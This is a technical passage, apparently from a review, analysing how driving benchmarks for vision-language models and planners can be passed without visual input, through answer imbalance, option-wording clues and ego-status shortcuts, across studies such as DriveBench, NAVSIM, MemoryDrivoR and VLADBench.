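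Some of the guessing relies on the question's text, which gives the marked object's camera and position. A car in the middle of the front view, for example, is probably driving ahead. Xie and colleagues tested this with Qwen2-VL-7B by drawing a red box around the object instead of giving its coordinates, so that removing the image also removed the box. Without the image, the model's accuracy was 56.5% with coordinates in the question and 50.0% without them, a difference of 13 questions out of 200. The lower score equals that of the constant answer.

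Tests with artificially damaged images gave similar results. Fog cut human accuracy from 93.3% to 33.3%, while GPT-4o scored 59.0% in clear conditions and 61.0% in fog. GPT-4o's score in clear conditions was hardly above the score from always giving the same answer, so it had little accuracy to lose, and its steadiness in fog is not good evidence of robustness.

The scoring of open-ended questions can reward a plausible guess, even though there are no fixed options to choose from. GPT-3.5 graded the answers with a detailed marking scheme, and GPT-4o kept about 96% of its score on prediction and planning without images. In one planning example, the reference answer was to keep going at the same speed. With the image, Qwen2-VL-72B reported a nonexistent stop sign and advised stopping, which scored 43 out of 100. Without the image, it guessed that the object was a pedestrian or something stationary,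 advised slowing down or stopping, and scored 77. On prediction, however, Qwen2-VL-72B's score fell from 49.4 to 5.6 without images.

Xie and colleagues also ran four models on BDD-OIA, a dataset about which action a car should take. Removing the image lowered three models' scores noticeably. Phi-3.5, for example, fell from 29.1 to 15.4 on a scale of 0 to 100. Three models had the same blind score (the score without the image), 15.44, which would happen if all three defaulted to the same answer. This small check shows that blind scores depend a lot on the question set.

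DriveBench provides limited evidence about unfamiliar scenes. All its images come from nuScenes, and adding synthetic snow to a Boston street does not show how a model would handle a street in another city. Xie and colleagues also gave priority to questions that GPT-4o could interpret, taking this as a sign that a single frame held enough visual evidence, though they kept some that GPT-4o got wrong and people could answer. This selection may favour GPT-4o in the comparison. It may also have favoured guessable questions, because GPT-4o does equally well without the images, which makes its correct answers weak proof that the evidence was visible.

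The results for the two models trained specifically for driving are harder to interpret. The 200 moments come from DriveLM's training portion, which DriveLM-Agent had presumably seen, yet it scored only 40.0%. Dolphins, fine-tuned mainly on another dataset, BDD, scored 7.0% with images. Xie and colleagues see this as a failure to generalise to a different dataset or question format. A score so far below guessing suggests that the format was the problem, since a model that misunderstood every image but still chose an option would score higher.

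### Wrong options that give the answer away

The options in a multiple-choice benchmark can contain clues to the answer even when the correct answers are evenly distributed. Kulgod, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Text Bias in Synthetically Generated MCQAs for VLMs in Autonomous Driving*, describe such a case at the robotaxi company Zoox. They started with about 60,000 ten-second clips showing traffic from above. Rules had labelled what one chosen road user was doing in each clip, such as turning, reversing or changing lane, and the labels were nearly balanced. Google's general-purpose model Gemini 2.5 turned each label into a question and a correct answer in ordinary language, then wrote three wrong options.

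The test appeared sound because the correct answer was equally likely to be in any of the four positions and a manual check of a random sample found no obvious giveaways. General-purpose models without the video also scored only somewhat above the 25% expected from guessing: 29.6% for Qwen2-VL-7B, 32.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 38.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored highest, had also written the options, so it may have recognised something in its own phrasing.

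Kulgod and colleagues then fine-tuned a small model, Qwen2-VL-2B, on the training questions. It scored 93.8% on the test with video. With the video blanked out, it still scored 91.9% on questions that did not offer "not visible" as an option. Where "not visible" was one of the wrong options, it picked the right manoeuvre 64.7% of the time despite the blank video. The model had learned in training to tell correct answers from invented ones by their wording, though the researchers do not identify the clues.

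Kulgod and colleagues replaced the invented wrong options with correct answers to other questions that had different labels, changing only the name of the road user. Each sentence is now right for some clips and wrong for others, so its style no longer indicates whether it is correct. A model trained on the new questions scored 27.9% without video, close to the score expected from guessing. Where "not visible" was a wrong option, the model now chose the right manoeuvre only 0.2% of the time, because it nearly always answered "not visible", which is a sensible reply to a blank screen.

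With video, the model scored 75.7% on the new questions and 93.8% on the old ones. Some of the drop may be because the new questions were harder, since the wrong options had changed. When the team also trained the vision encoder and left out the answer options early in training, so that the model had to write its own answers, it scored 92.1% with video and 29.9% without. The model probably hadn't needed to learn from the video before, because the old options contained clues to the answer.

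The gap between 38.1% and 91.9% is the most important result for anyone checking a benchmark. A blind test of an off-the-shelf model finds only the clues that model can already use, so a low score is weak evidence that a benchmark has no such clues. If the benchmark comes with a training portion made in the same way, a stricter test is to train a model on that portion and then test it without the visual input. The Zoox result comes from one small model, one task and overhead clips instead of camera images, and Kulgod and colleagues suggest that Gemini's unfamiliarity with such clips may have made its wrong options easier to spot. The size of the effect in other driving benchmarks has yet to be measured.

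### A benchmark on which the blind model abstains

*Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision–Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Nguyen, Chowdhury and Das, 2026) presents DriveAnswer, a benchmark in which models must sometimes decline to answer. Each of its 20,151 questions has two versions, one with enough images to justify an answer and one that lacks something essential, for which the correct response is to abstain. For example, a model needs several frames to decide whether a pedestrian is moving, but the second version provides only one, in which the pedestrian may still be clearly visible.

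With images, Gemma-4-12B answered 67.3% of the answerable versions correctly on the six main question types, but it got both versions right for only 44.4% of questions. It often answered when it should have abstained. Nguyen and colleagues then removed all the images but kept the question, the permitted answers and the list of cameras and times. Accuracy on the 2,991 answerable versions fell to 3.31%, and the model abstained on 2,884 of them.

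Unlike the models in DriveBench, this one abstained on nearly all questions when it had no image. Its accuracy of 3.31% mainly reflects those abstentions, so it doesn't show that the answers are hard to guess. The model answered only 107 questions and got 99 of them right, or about 93%. Those 107 were presumably the easiest to guess, so the rate would fall if it had to answer every question. On one small group of 29 questions, about whether a nearby moment reveals something hidden in the main frame, the model got 51.7% right without images, which Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

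Some answers are also still much more common than others. A seventh question type asks whether the car should proceed, slow down or stop, and always choosing "slow" scores 77.0%, nearly as high as the share of "going straight" answers in DriveLM. Nguyen and colleagues also report balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on each of the three answers. A constant answer gets 100% on one and 0% on the other two, so its balanced accuracy is 33.3% however uneven the test is. The same measure would have exposed the constant answer in DriveLM without any questions being removed.

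The blind run used Gemma-4-12B before any training on the benchmark. After fine-tuning, the model got both versions right for about 82% of questions, but there is no blind run of the fine-tuned model. Given the Zoox study, that is a real gap. The unanswerable version often has fewer images, and the input names the camera and time of each one, so a model could learn to abstain whenever the list is short. The results on 201 questions about whether another camera reveals a hidden object are consistent with this. The fine-tuned model got both versions right every time, yet it located all the relevant objects for at most 21% of the questions. It may instead have been bad only at drawing boxes, and a blind run would help to show which explanation is right.

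### Why a blind test does not measure coverage

DriveAnswer takes all its images from nuScenes, and its test portion has 38 scenes. A blind model would do just as badly if all 38 showed the same street, because blind tests measure whether a model needs the images, not how much the images cover. A benchmark can therefore do well on blind tests and still have poor coverage.

Blind tests also miss any shortcut that relies on the image, such as recognising a junction where cars usually wait. Removing the image removes this cue too, so the score drops sharply and the model appears to have been using the traffic in the scene. Detecting the shortcut requires testing the model on images of junctions that were not in its training data.

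Adding places and sources does not by itself make a benchmark harder to pass without the images. If the car goes straight 80% of the time in every source, a model that always answers "straight" scores 80%, whether the benchmark has one source or twelve. Xie and colleagues found that most answers in BDD-X, which comes from a different set of recordings, describe the car as stopping or going ahead. Cars mostly do one or the other wherever they are, so a benchmark needs deliberate selection of examples or balanced scoring to correct for this.

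Both problems affect comparisons between subgroups. If "going ahead" is the right answer to 90% of questions in one country and 60% in another, a model that always gives that answer without using the image will score 30 points lower in the second country, and the gap will look like a failure to generalise to foreign roads. A comparison between countries or datasets therefore needs a blind score and a constant-answer score for each, alongside the score with images.

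## Planning tests passed without seeing the traffic

A model that outputs a path can also score well without the camera image. It can simply continue the car's current motion, which is the equivalent of always answering "going ahead". For that it needs only the ego status (the car's own speed, acceleration and navigation command). In 2023 this ego-status shortcut was enough to match the best planners on nuScenes. Newer tests have largely removed this shortcut, but in 2026 a planner came close to the top score on one of them using only the ego status and stored image features from other drives along the same streets.

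### Scoring a path on nuScenes

nuScenes planners are compared on the two usual open-loop measures. The distance from the human driver's path is called the *L2 error*, and the scorer averages it over six planned positions in three seconds. For the *collision rate*, the scorer places a box the size of the car at each planned position and checks whether it overlaps a vehicle or pedestrian in the recording.

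Both measures are crude. If the human driver overtook a parked van and the model planned to wait behind it, the model gets a large L2 error even though its plan was safe. The collision check often divides the road into half-metre squares. Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) found in *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* that about 2% of the human drivers' own paths then count as collisions, although none of the drivers hit anything. The navigation command also reveals part of the path the model is supposed to predict. It is commonly set to "turn left" or "turn right" whenever the human driver moved more than 2 metres sideways in the next three seconds.

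### Matching camera-based planners from the car's own motion

Zhai and colleagues at Baidu built AD-MLP, a planner with no camera input. It is a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), one of the simplest kinds of neural network, and it receives 21 numbers: four past positions and headings of the car, its velocity and acceleration, and the navigation command. Its average L2 error was 0.29 m, compared with 0.37 m for VAD and 1.03 m for UniAD, two leading camera-based planners of the time (neither is a VLM). AD-MLP had a slightly higher collision rate than VAD (0.19% versus 0.14%), but the difference was only two or three of the 4,819 test samples. Zhai and colleagues called their own model an "impractical toy" that could not work on real roads.

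The past positions are a debatable input because a human driver produced them. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) dropped them and called the resulting planner Ego-MLP. They also ran UniAD and VAD with and without the ego status, and scored every planner with the same code on a finer grid, so their collision rates differ from those above. They introduced the curb collision rate, which measures how often a planned path crosses the edge of the road.

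| Planner | Cameras | Ego status | L2 error | Collisions | Curb collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | yes | no | 1.03 m | 0.77% | 1.93% |
| UniAD | yes | yes | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| VAD | yes | no | 1.25 m | 1.09% | 3.82% |
| VAD | yes | yes | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| Ego-MLP | no | yes | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| Straight on at current speed | no | yes | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |

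On the two usual measures, the camera planners match Ego-MLP only when they also have the ego status. The curb measure distinguishes them from Ego-MLP, though even there Ego-MLP is not far behind VAD.

These scores don't show whether VAD was using its cameras, so Li, Yu and colleagues gave it blank images. Its object detection failed completely, yet its L2 error rose only from 0.37 m to 0.46 m. When they kept the original images and halved the speed VAD received as input, the error rose to 3.19 m. This is stronger evidence than Ego-MLP's score because it comes from changing the camera planner's own inputs.

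### Why straight driving makes this possible

A car moving in a straight line at speed *v* with steady acceleration *a* covers *vt* + ½*at*² metres in *t* seconds. At 10 m/s it covers 30 m in three seconds, or 27.75 m if it is braking gently at 0.5 m/s². A planner given *v* and *a* can calculate both distances without a camera. The camera only helps if the driver is about to do something that does not yet show in the car's motion, which is uncommon within three seconds.

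Li, Yu and colleagues report that 73.9% of nuScenes is driving straight on and that turns make up only 13% of the scenes used for evaluation. One of their experiments shows how this mix can lead researchers to choose the wrong design. They added a map-reading task to a simple camera planner that had no ego status. Its collision rate fell from 2.25% to 0.78% on turns but rose from 0.40% to 0.91% on straight stretches. The overall rate rose from 0.59% to 0.89%, so map reading appears harmful. If the rates for turns and straight stretches stayed the same, map reading would lower the overall collision rate on any benchmark with more than about 26% turns.

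Tang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status*, also split their results by type of driving. They say about 75% of the driving is straight and warn that this can mask a model's weaknesses. VAD's average error was about 0.6 m on straight stretches and 0.91 m on turns. Their planner, AdaptiveAD, makes one plan from the scene and another from the car's motion, then combines them. Its error was 0.47 m on straight stretches and 0.63 m on a separate selection of turning scenes, where VAD's was 0.92 m.

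AdaptiveAD is better on turns, but it still relies on the ego status. When Tang and colleagues set the speed input to zero, AdaptiveAD's overall error rose from 0.47 m to 4.08 m, and VAD's from 0.61 m to 5.54 m. Both errors grew roughly ninefold, so AdaptiveAD is "markedly more resilient", as they describe it, only in absolute terms.

### NAVSIM's answer to the shortcut

Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2024) designed the *NAVSIM* benchmark to fix these problems. They started with 120 hours of real driving from the nuPlan dataset and removed easy scenes, where a car that held its speed and direction would score above 80 out of 100. They also removed scenes where the human driver scored below 80, since those often had faulty labels. The filtering lowered the score for holding speed and direction from 79 to 22 and raised the human drivers' score from 91 to 95. About 12,000 test scenes remain.

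The scoring is different as well. The planner sees the scene once and commits to a path for four seconds. A simple simulation then moves the car along that path while the other road users repeat their recorded movements, whatever the car does. The result is the PDM score, or PDMS, named after a rule-based planner called the Predictive Driver Model:

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12

NC (no at-fault collision) is 0 if the car causes a collision with another road user, 0.5 if it hits a static object, and otherwise 1. DAC (drivable area compliance) is 0 if the car leaves the road. A zero on either therefore reduces the score for the whole scene to zero. EP (ego progress) compares the distance covered with an estimate of how far the car could safely have gone. TTC (time to collision) is 1 if the car keeps a safe gap, and C is 1 if the ride is comfortable. Papers usually multiply the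 result by 100.

Under this rule, a safe path that differs from the human's can get full marks, which is an improvement on L2 error. But the formula penalises cautious driving only lightly. A path with no progress and no other fault still scores 7/12, or 58 points, and a 10-point loss of progress lowers the score by only about 4 points.

The old shortcut of planning without sensors works poorly on NAVSIM. An MLP given only the ego status scored 65.6 in the original tests and 66.4 on the later leaderboard, while the planners with sensors scored 83 to 84 and the human drivers 94.8. The sensor planners also don't depend heavily on the ego status. TransFuser, which uses cameras and lidar, lost only 1.5 to 2.6 points when Dauner and colleagues trained it without speed and acceleration. *GWMDriveVLA* (2026) reports a similar result for a VLA, which scored 86.8 and lost 0.6 points without the ego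 state. These results seemed to rule out the shortcut, at least on NAVSIM.

### Driving on memory

*Driving on Memory* (Löwens, Funke and Condurache, 2026) tries a different substitute for the camera. It separates static information about a place, such as its lanes, crossings and usual amount of traffic, from dynamic information, such as where the other cars are right now. It then tests how high a planner can score with only the static information.

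Löwens and colleagues began with DrivoR, a camera-based planner that Kirby, Boulch and colleagues introduced in *Driving on Registers* (2026). DrivoR condenses the camera images into 64 short lists of numbers, called tokens. It then generates 64 possible paths, predicts how well each would score, and picks the path with the highest predicted score. Löwens and colleagues ran DrivoR's image encoder over the training drives and stored the tokens with the car's position and heading when each image was recorded.

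In the test, their version, MemoryDrivoR, gets no image of the current scene. It retrieves up to ten stored memories recorded within 20 metres of the car, at most one from each drive, along with their positions relative to the car. Most come from drives several weeks before or after the test scene. A small network compresses each memory from 64 tokens to 8, and the planner uses these in place of the current images, together with the ego status. The stored tokens contain traces of the cars that were there when the memory was recorded, but those cars are not in the current scene, and the compression removes more information about them than about the road layout.

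The results on the first version of NAVSIM are below. AutoVLA and ReCogDrive are both VLM-based.

| Planner | View of the scene | No at-fault collision | Stays on road | Progress | PDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrivoR | current cameras | 99.0 | 98.9 | 90.0 | 93.7 |
| MemoryDrivoR | memories | 98.3 | 98.5 | 86.0 | 91.1 |
| ReCogDrive | current cameras | 97.9 | 97.3 | 87.3 | 90.8 |
| AutoVLA | current cameras | 98.4 | 95.6 | 81.9 | 89.1 |
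| DrivoR | none | 96.1 | 85.6 | 62.8 | 72.9 |
| Ego-status MLP | none | 93.1 | 78.3 | 63.2 | 66.4 |

A planner that cannot see any cars on the road scores higher than both VLM-based planners. It scores 2.6 points lower than DrivoR with cameras, and by the scoring formula, slower progress accounts for roughly 1.7 of those points.

MemoryDrivoR's collision score is more surprising than its ability to stay on the road, which memory easily explains. Löwens and colleagues found that it drives more cautiously than DrivoR, particularly where traffic is usually dense, and a slower car encounters fewer other vehicles over four seconds. The planner also receives the ego status as input, so if the human driver had already begun to brake for a red light, that deceleration and the memory of a crossing ahead are enough to make it continue braking. Even in the 5,409 scenes with a vehicle directly ahead,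 MemoryDrivoR scored 90.7 against DrivoR's 93.4.

An ordinary detailed map was less useful than the memories. The planner scored 86.6 with the ego status and a map, while even one memory per scene was enough for 89.8. Memories can also record how busy a place tends to be, which may explain the difference, though the two versions encode their inputs differently.

### Where memory was not enough

Löwens and colleagues repeated the comparison on several other tests. Every row below compares versions of the same planner, all of which receive the ego status.

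| Test | Current cameras | Memories | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAVSIM, version 2 | 46.7 | 45.0 | 28.3 |
| RealEngine, open loop | 86.6 | 87.1 | 65.6 |
| RealEngine, closed loop | 88.2 | 72.3 | 55.1 |
| RealEngine, added road users | 53.8 | 28.1 | 39.2 |
| HUGSIM | 36.4 | 32.2 | 29.1 |
| Bench2Drive, driving score | 61.0 | 34.7 | 11.6 |
| Bench2Drive, routes completed without fault | 30.5% | 9.5% | 2.4% |

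The second version of NAVSIM has other cars that react, and it tests the planner again from artificially shifted positions. Memory is still nearly enough to pass it, but is clearly not enough for Bench2Drive, which has 220 routes in the CARLA simulator.

RealEngine gives the best clue to the reason, because it uses 14 scenes from NAVSIM. In open loop, a planner without cameras does as well as one with them. In closed loop, on the same scenes and over the same short period, it falls 16 points behind. A human driver's speed and braking contain information about the traffic, because the human could see it. The planner loses this information in closed loop, because after its first step the ego status describes its own driving instead of the human's.

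Artificially added road users make the test harder still. On an ordinary recording, a planner can learn that a certain junction is usually busy and slow down there, but it cannot anticipate an added car. In these tests, of which there were only 21, a planner relying on memory did worse than one with no view at all, perhaps because a planner that knows the road drives farther and so meets more of the added cars.

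Bench2Drive removes another clue by starting every route with the car at a standstill, so the initial ego status gives no information about what lies ahead. Its routes are also much longer than four seconds. Those MemoryDrivoR completed averaged about 110 m and 79 seconds, and the gap in collisions widened as a route went on. The largest losses came in situations where a driver has to look. With pedestrians and cyclists, for example, the driving score fell from 64.5 with cameras to 28.2 with memory, while for merging and lane changes it fell only from 54.6 to 43.2. In one type of scenario, where a car joins a motorway, MemoryDrivoR completed all five routes by always slowing down before the junction.

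The caution that works on NAVSIM can also fail on Bench2Drive. When MemoryDrivoR selected paths using its own scoring, it often did not move off at all. Löwens and colleagues had to make it select paths by progress alone, which raised its driving score from 26.6 to 34.7. The camera version did not need this change, so the comparison is not perfectly like for like, but the change favours the memory version.

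A long test is not necessarily demanding. HUGSIM runs in closed loop for up to 56 seconds, yet even the planner with no view of the scene gets 80% of the camera version's score. Its 87 scenarios come from only 12 routes, most of them straight.

### Holding out a city

MemoryDrivoR needs earlier drives along the test streets, which raises the suspicion that ordinary camera planners have memorised those streets, since they train on many of them. If so, the remedy would be to test in a new city.

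To check whether the scores came from memorised streets, Löwens and colleagues trained the camera version of DrivoR without any data from Pittsburgh and tested it only there. It scored 42.7 on NAVSIM's second version, against 39.0 when the training data included Pittsburgh. On Bench2Drive, leaving two of the simulated towns out of training changed the driving score in those towns from 61.0 to 61.2. Both scores should have dropped sharply if memorisation had been their main source. Löwens and colleagues conclude that overfitting to locations is an unlikely explanation. That seems right for this planner and these places, but one city and two simulated towns are not many, and Pittsburgh may resemble the other training cities closely enough for the planner to do well there anyway.

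The experiment also shows that testing in a held-out city does not by itself establish whether a planner responds to traffic. A planner with a camera can see the lanes and kerbs of a street it has never visited, follow them cautiously, and still ignore the other cars. A benchmark could therefore include streets from twelve countries and still be passable without any reaction to traffic. More diversity in how other road users behave would help address that weakness.

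### What this means for VLMs

If a planner that reacts to traffic and one that follows the road cautiously without seeing the traffic would both score about 91 on NAVSIM, a score of 91 gives no reason to believe a planner is one rather than the other. MemoryDrivoR shows that this is roughly the situation for ReCogDrive's 90.8 and AutoVLA's 89.1. A better planner also has little room to stand out, since DrivoR itself reaches 94.6 with extra simulated training data and the human drivers score 94.8.

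MemoryDrivoR's NAVSIM score is evidence about the benchmark and does not show that AutoVLA and ReCogDrive ignore other cars. On Bench2Drive, AutoVLA has a driving score of 78.8, ReCogDrive 71.4 and MemoryDrivoR 34.7, the exact reverse of their order on NAVSIM. The scores of AutoVLA and ReCogDrive would be hard to explain if these VLM-based planners made no use of their visual input.

To find out which inputs a VLM uses, researchers have to change them. He, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?*, tested Impromptu-VLA, which receives one front image and a text description of the car's state and its past three seconds. Without the image, its L2 error on nuScenes rose only from 0.311 m to 0.333 m. This matters because nuScenes is still used to compare such models. The 2025 survey by Hu and colleagues ranks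 VLAs by their L2 error and collision rate there, and lists ego status among their possible inputs.

Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, trained VLMs without images on about 50,000 examples from nuPlan, the dataset behind NAVSIM. The text gave the car's state, its past positions and its navigation goal. A model trained on this text alone planned at least as well as one that also had the images. Removing the text information made planning much worse. The result could mean that nuPlan's scenes rarely require vision, or that this training failed to teach the models to use it, but the experiment does not establish which.

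*Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (Cercola, Luo and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence that at least one VLA can fail to react to an obstacle. The study tested Alpamayo-1.5, a driving model that writes out its reasoning before planning, on pairs of simulated scenes that were identical except for a stationary obstacle in the car's lane. A simple classifier could detect the obstacle almost perfectly from the model's internal representation of the images, but 58.1% of the planned paths ran into it. On real recordings, removing the history of the car's own motion changed the planned speed and distance about ten times as much as blanking the cameras did.

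Ordinary tests would have been unlikely to reveal this. In 273 real scenes with a stationary object ahead, only 2.5% of Alpamayo's plans touched the object, mostly because the objects were cars parked at the kerb and the vehicle didn't need to brake. Cercola and colleagues searched nuScenes for moments when a moving car is still approaching a stationary obstacle in its path at speed, and found only a few frames. Human drivers in Boston brake earlier than that, and presumably drivers elsewhere do too, so recordings from more cities would add few such moments.

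## Comparisons across many tasks and data sources

Besides adding cities, a benchmark's makers can broaden it by asking more kinds of question and using scenes from more datasets. Li and colleagues did both in VLADBench. They break scores down by task but never by dataset, so their results show large differences between tasks that a model's average score would obscure, but much less about how performance varies with the source of the images.

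### What VLADBench contains

VLADBench has about 12,000 questions on 2,000 static and 3,000 dynamic scenes. The questions fall into five domains, subdivided into 11 aspects and 29 tasks.

| Domain | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic knowledge | 2,369 | How many seconds are left on this green light? |
| Element recognition | 2,812 | What is the obstacle on the road? |
| Traffic graphs | 3,090 | Which lane does this sign apply to? |
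| Target attributes | 1,303 | Is the cyclist about to move into the car's lane? |
| Decisions and planning | 2,418 | Should the car keep its speed, slow down or stop? |

The 12 source datasets cover different subjects. One is a German collection of traffic signs, JAAD focuses on pedestrians, CODA on unusual objects, and RS10K on how signs relate to lanes. Li and colleagues hand-picked difficult scenes and avoided objects so prominent that a model would recognise them at once. Low scores are partly due to this selection.

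The design avoids two weaknesses of older benchmarks. There are about 2.4 questions per scene, so they overlap far less than those in nuScenes-QA, which has about 14 per frame. With a within-scene correlation of 0.3, the 12,000 questions would carry as much information as about 8,450 independent ones. The wrong options are also correct answers to other questions in the same task, so a model should not be able to identify them by their style. The Zoox team chose wrong options the same way.

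On each task, a model can get up to 20 of the 100 points for following the requested answer format, so the scores are not percentages of correct answers. The other 80 points depend on accuracy and, for some tasks, on related measures such as how well a predicted box overlaps the true one. A model that follows the format but gets every answer wrong scores 20, and one that guesses among four options scores about 40.

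### The spread behind an average

Of the existing models that Li and colleagues tested, Qwen2.5-VL-72B had the highest overall score, 61.03, followed by GPT-4o with 58.92. GPT-4o scored 78.96 on right of way but only 47.79 on judging other road users' intentions. On one of the intention tasks, judging whether a vehicle is about to cut in, it scored 23.54, hardly more than the points awarded for format. The driving model Dolphins had the best score on that task, 86.70, but scored only 34.97 overall.

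Extremes like these can arise when a model gives the same answer to every question, and the detailed scores in Li and colleagues' supplement contain a clear case. One task with 784 questions asks whether a car may legally change from one marked lane to another. LLaVA-Video-7B scored 75.31 on it, while Qwen2-VL-7B and InternVL2-76B both scored exactly 44.69. If a share *p* of the correct answers is "yes", a model that always answers "yes" scores 20 + 80*p*, and one that always answers "no" scores 20 + 80(1 − *p*). Those two scores add up to 120, as do 75.31 and 44.69. The results are consistent with 542 of the 784 questions having the same correct answer, LLaVA-Video-7B always giving that answer, and the other two models always giving the opposite one.

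If so, LLaVA-Video-72B, at 77.23, was the only model compared that did better than a constant answer, and GPT-4o, at 63.70, did much worse. DriveLM's answers had a similar imbalance, and using 12 sources did not prevent it here. The right-of-way answers may be imbalanced too. Nine models with 4 to 72 billion parameters and GPT-4o, whose size is undisclosed, all scored between about 79 and 81 on this task, although models of such different sizes would normally differ a good deal.

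The overall score also depends on how many questions each task has, because it is an average over all 11,193 questions outside path planning. Matching signs to lanes has 1,072 questions and vehicle behaviour has 80, so sign matching counts 13 times as much, though nothing suggests that it matters 13 times as much for safety.

All these models date from early 2025 or before. *Qwen-Drive-1.0*, by Alibaba's Qwen team, reports VLADBench scores for 13 newer models, the largest with 32 billion parameters. The team's general-purpose Qwen3.5-4B scored 65.38, compared with 46.21 for InternVL2-4B in the original tests. The two sets of scores are only roughly comparable, because the Qwen team says only that its protocol was multiple choice. The team's driving version of Qwen3.5-4B scored 66.52 and Google's Gemma4-12B scored 57.90, while Alpamayo-1.5, the driving model that often failed to brake for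 obstacles, scored 9.13. In *XEmbodied*, Qian, Xie and colleagues (2026) report that their model, developed with the carmaker Xiaomi, beat its competitors on VLADBench. Its training data included LingoQA, which is one of VLADBench's 12 sources.

### A driving model and its base model

DriveLM-4B is InternVL2-4B after further training on DriveLM's questions. It is a different model from DriveLM-Agent. The training barely changed the overall VLADBench score, which fell from 46.21 to 45.75. The last column below shows each aspect's change in score multiplied by its share of the questions.

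| Aspect | Questions | InternVL2-4B | DriveLM-4B | Effect on overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signals and signs | 2,060 | 48.97 | 55.04 | +1.12 |
| Right of way | 309 | 80.58 | 81.36 | +0.02 |
| Light and weather | 448 | 66.83 | 64.46 | −0.09 |
| Road users, lanes, obstacles | 2,364 | 51.90 | 52.80 | +0.19 |
| Relations of signs and lights | 1,966 | 29.09 | 26.19 | −0.51 |
| Lane relations | 1,124 | 45.72 | 21.19 | −2.46 |
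| Intentions | 1,124 | 41.56 | 47.13 | +0.56 |
| Past behaviour | 179 | 44.13 | 40.78 | −0.05 |
| Reasoning about the car's actions | 1,283 | 46.47 | 55.95 | +1.09 |
| Driving decisions | 336 | 47.62 | 37.26 | −0.31 |

Without the lane-relation questions, DriveLM-4B would have scored about 2 points higher than its base model. The training would have looked successful on a benchmark that left these questions out and very harmful on one made up mostly of them, which is good evidence that benchmarks should cover diverse tasks.

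Li and colleagues write that DriveLM-4B does significantly worse than its base model on target attributes, but their tables don't support this. Target attributes consist of intentions and past behaviour, and their average score, weighted by number of questions, rose from about 41.9 to 46.3. The large drop is in traffic graphs, from 35.1 to 24.4, so the text may name the wrong domain.

Most of that loss comes from the lane-change task, on which the score fell from 44.76 to 13.88. The base model, InternVL2-4B, scored almost exactly what it would get by always giving the less common answer. DriveLM-4B's 13.88 is below the 20 points available for format alone, so at least 30% of its replies must have broken the format. The training seems to have replaced a fixed answer with replies that were often in the wrong format. This is a defect in a model that has to follow instructions, but it is poor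 evidence that DriveLM-4B lost the ability to interpret lane markings, since there is little sign that InternVL2-4B ever had it.

Li and colleagues also tested a version trained on BDD's driving explanations instead of DriveLM's questions. It scored 51.32 overall and 51.19 on lane relations. The two training sets differ in their images, questions and form of answers, and any of these differences could explain the better result.

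### Training on one domain at a time

To study how the domains affect one another, Li and colleagues collected about 1.4 million driving questions from public datasets and had GPT-4 sort them into the five domains. They then trained InternVL2-4B on each domain separately and on all of them together, adding the same 1.3 million general questions each time. The table gives the change in VLADBench score relative to the original model.

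| Driving data in training | Traffic knowledge | Element recognition | Traffic graphs | Target attributes | Decisions and planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic knowledge | +8.67 | +4.00 | +1.28 | +13.15 | +18.73 |
| Element recognition | +2.83 | +7.19 | −2.44 | +12.09 | +15.41 |
| Traffic graphs | +5.36 | +9.04 | +14.64 | +8.31 | +9.05 |
| Target attributes | +4.23 | +5.79 | +4.14 | +9.35 | +15.35 |
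| Decisions and planning | +5.49 | +7.17 | −8.57 | +8.05 | +15.27 |
| All five | +14.50 | +8.11 | +13.01 | +9.67 | +20.41 |

Training on decisions and planning alone lowered the traffic-graph score by 8.57 points, while training on everything raised it by 13.01. A test limited to decisions would have shown a gain of 15 points but not the drop in the traffic-graph score.

Li and colleagues see a synergy between the domains, and training on all the data did beat training on a domain's own data in every domain except traffic graphs. But in three of the five domains, training on some single domain's data did better than training on the full mixture. For example, traffic-knowledge data raised the target-attribute score by 13.15 points, compared with 9.67 for the mixture and 9.35 for target-attribute data.

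Oddly, every training set, regardless of topic, raised scores on target attributes by at least 8 points and on decisions by at least 9. Something common to all the runs, such as the general questions or practice with the answer format, could explain much of this. A run with only the general questions would have shown how much. The full mixture also contains more driving questions than any single domain, so its advantage may come partly from the larger number of questions.

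The experiment shows little about how models handle unfamiliar image sources, because the training and test data have many sources in common. CODA, LingoQA, RS10K, DRAMA and HAD appear in both, as does nuScenes through DriveLM. LingoQA and DriveLM alone supply about 57% of the driving questions used for training, according to the supplement by Li and colleagues. The model trained on all the data scored 59.45 overall, slightly more than GPT-4o. Even if none of its training scenes recur in the test, it was trained on recordings from at least half of the test's sources.

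For path planning, Li and colleagues added about 4,000 nuScenes training samples. The model trained on all the data had an average error of 0.64 m, compared with 8.30 m for GPT-4o, which had no such training. GPT-4o's error is far larger than the error from driving straight ahead at the current speed, which the text input provides. Its poor result therefore probably has more to do with turning numbers into coordinates than with understanding the scene.

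### Separating the source from the task

In VLADBench, the source, the task, the answer format and the difficulty of the scenes all vary together. Questions about signs and lanes presumably rely heavily on RS10K, and those about odd obstacles on CODA, so even scores broken down by dataset would partly reflect differences between tasks. To isolate the effect of the source, researchers would have to ask the same questions, with the same options and a similar mix of answers, about scenes from each dataset.

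A smaller benchmark comes closer to this. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Drive-P2D*, which was previously called AutoDriDM, used front-camera images from three datasets:

| Source | Images | Questions | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 465 | 1,910 | objects, decisions |
| BDD100K | 450 | 3,220 | objects, decisions, scene conditions |
| KITTI | 380 | 1,520 | objects, decisions |

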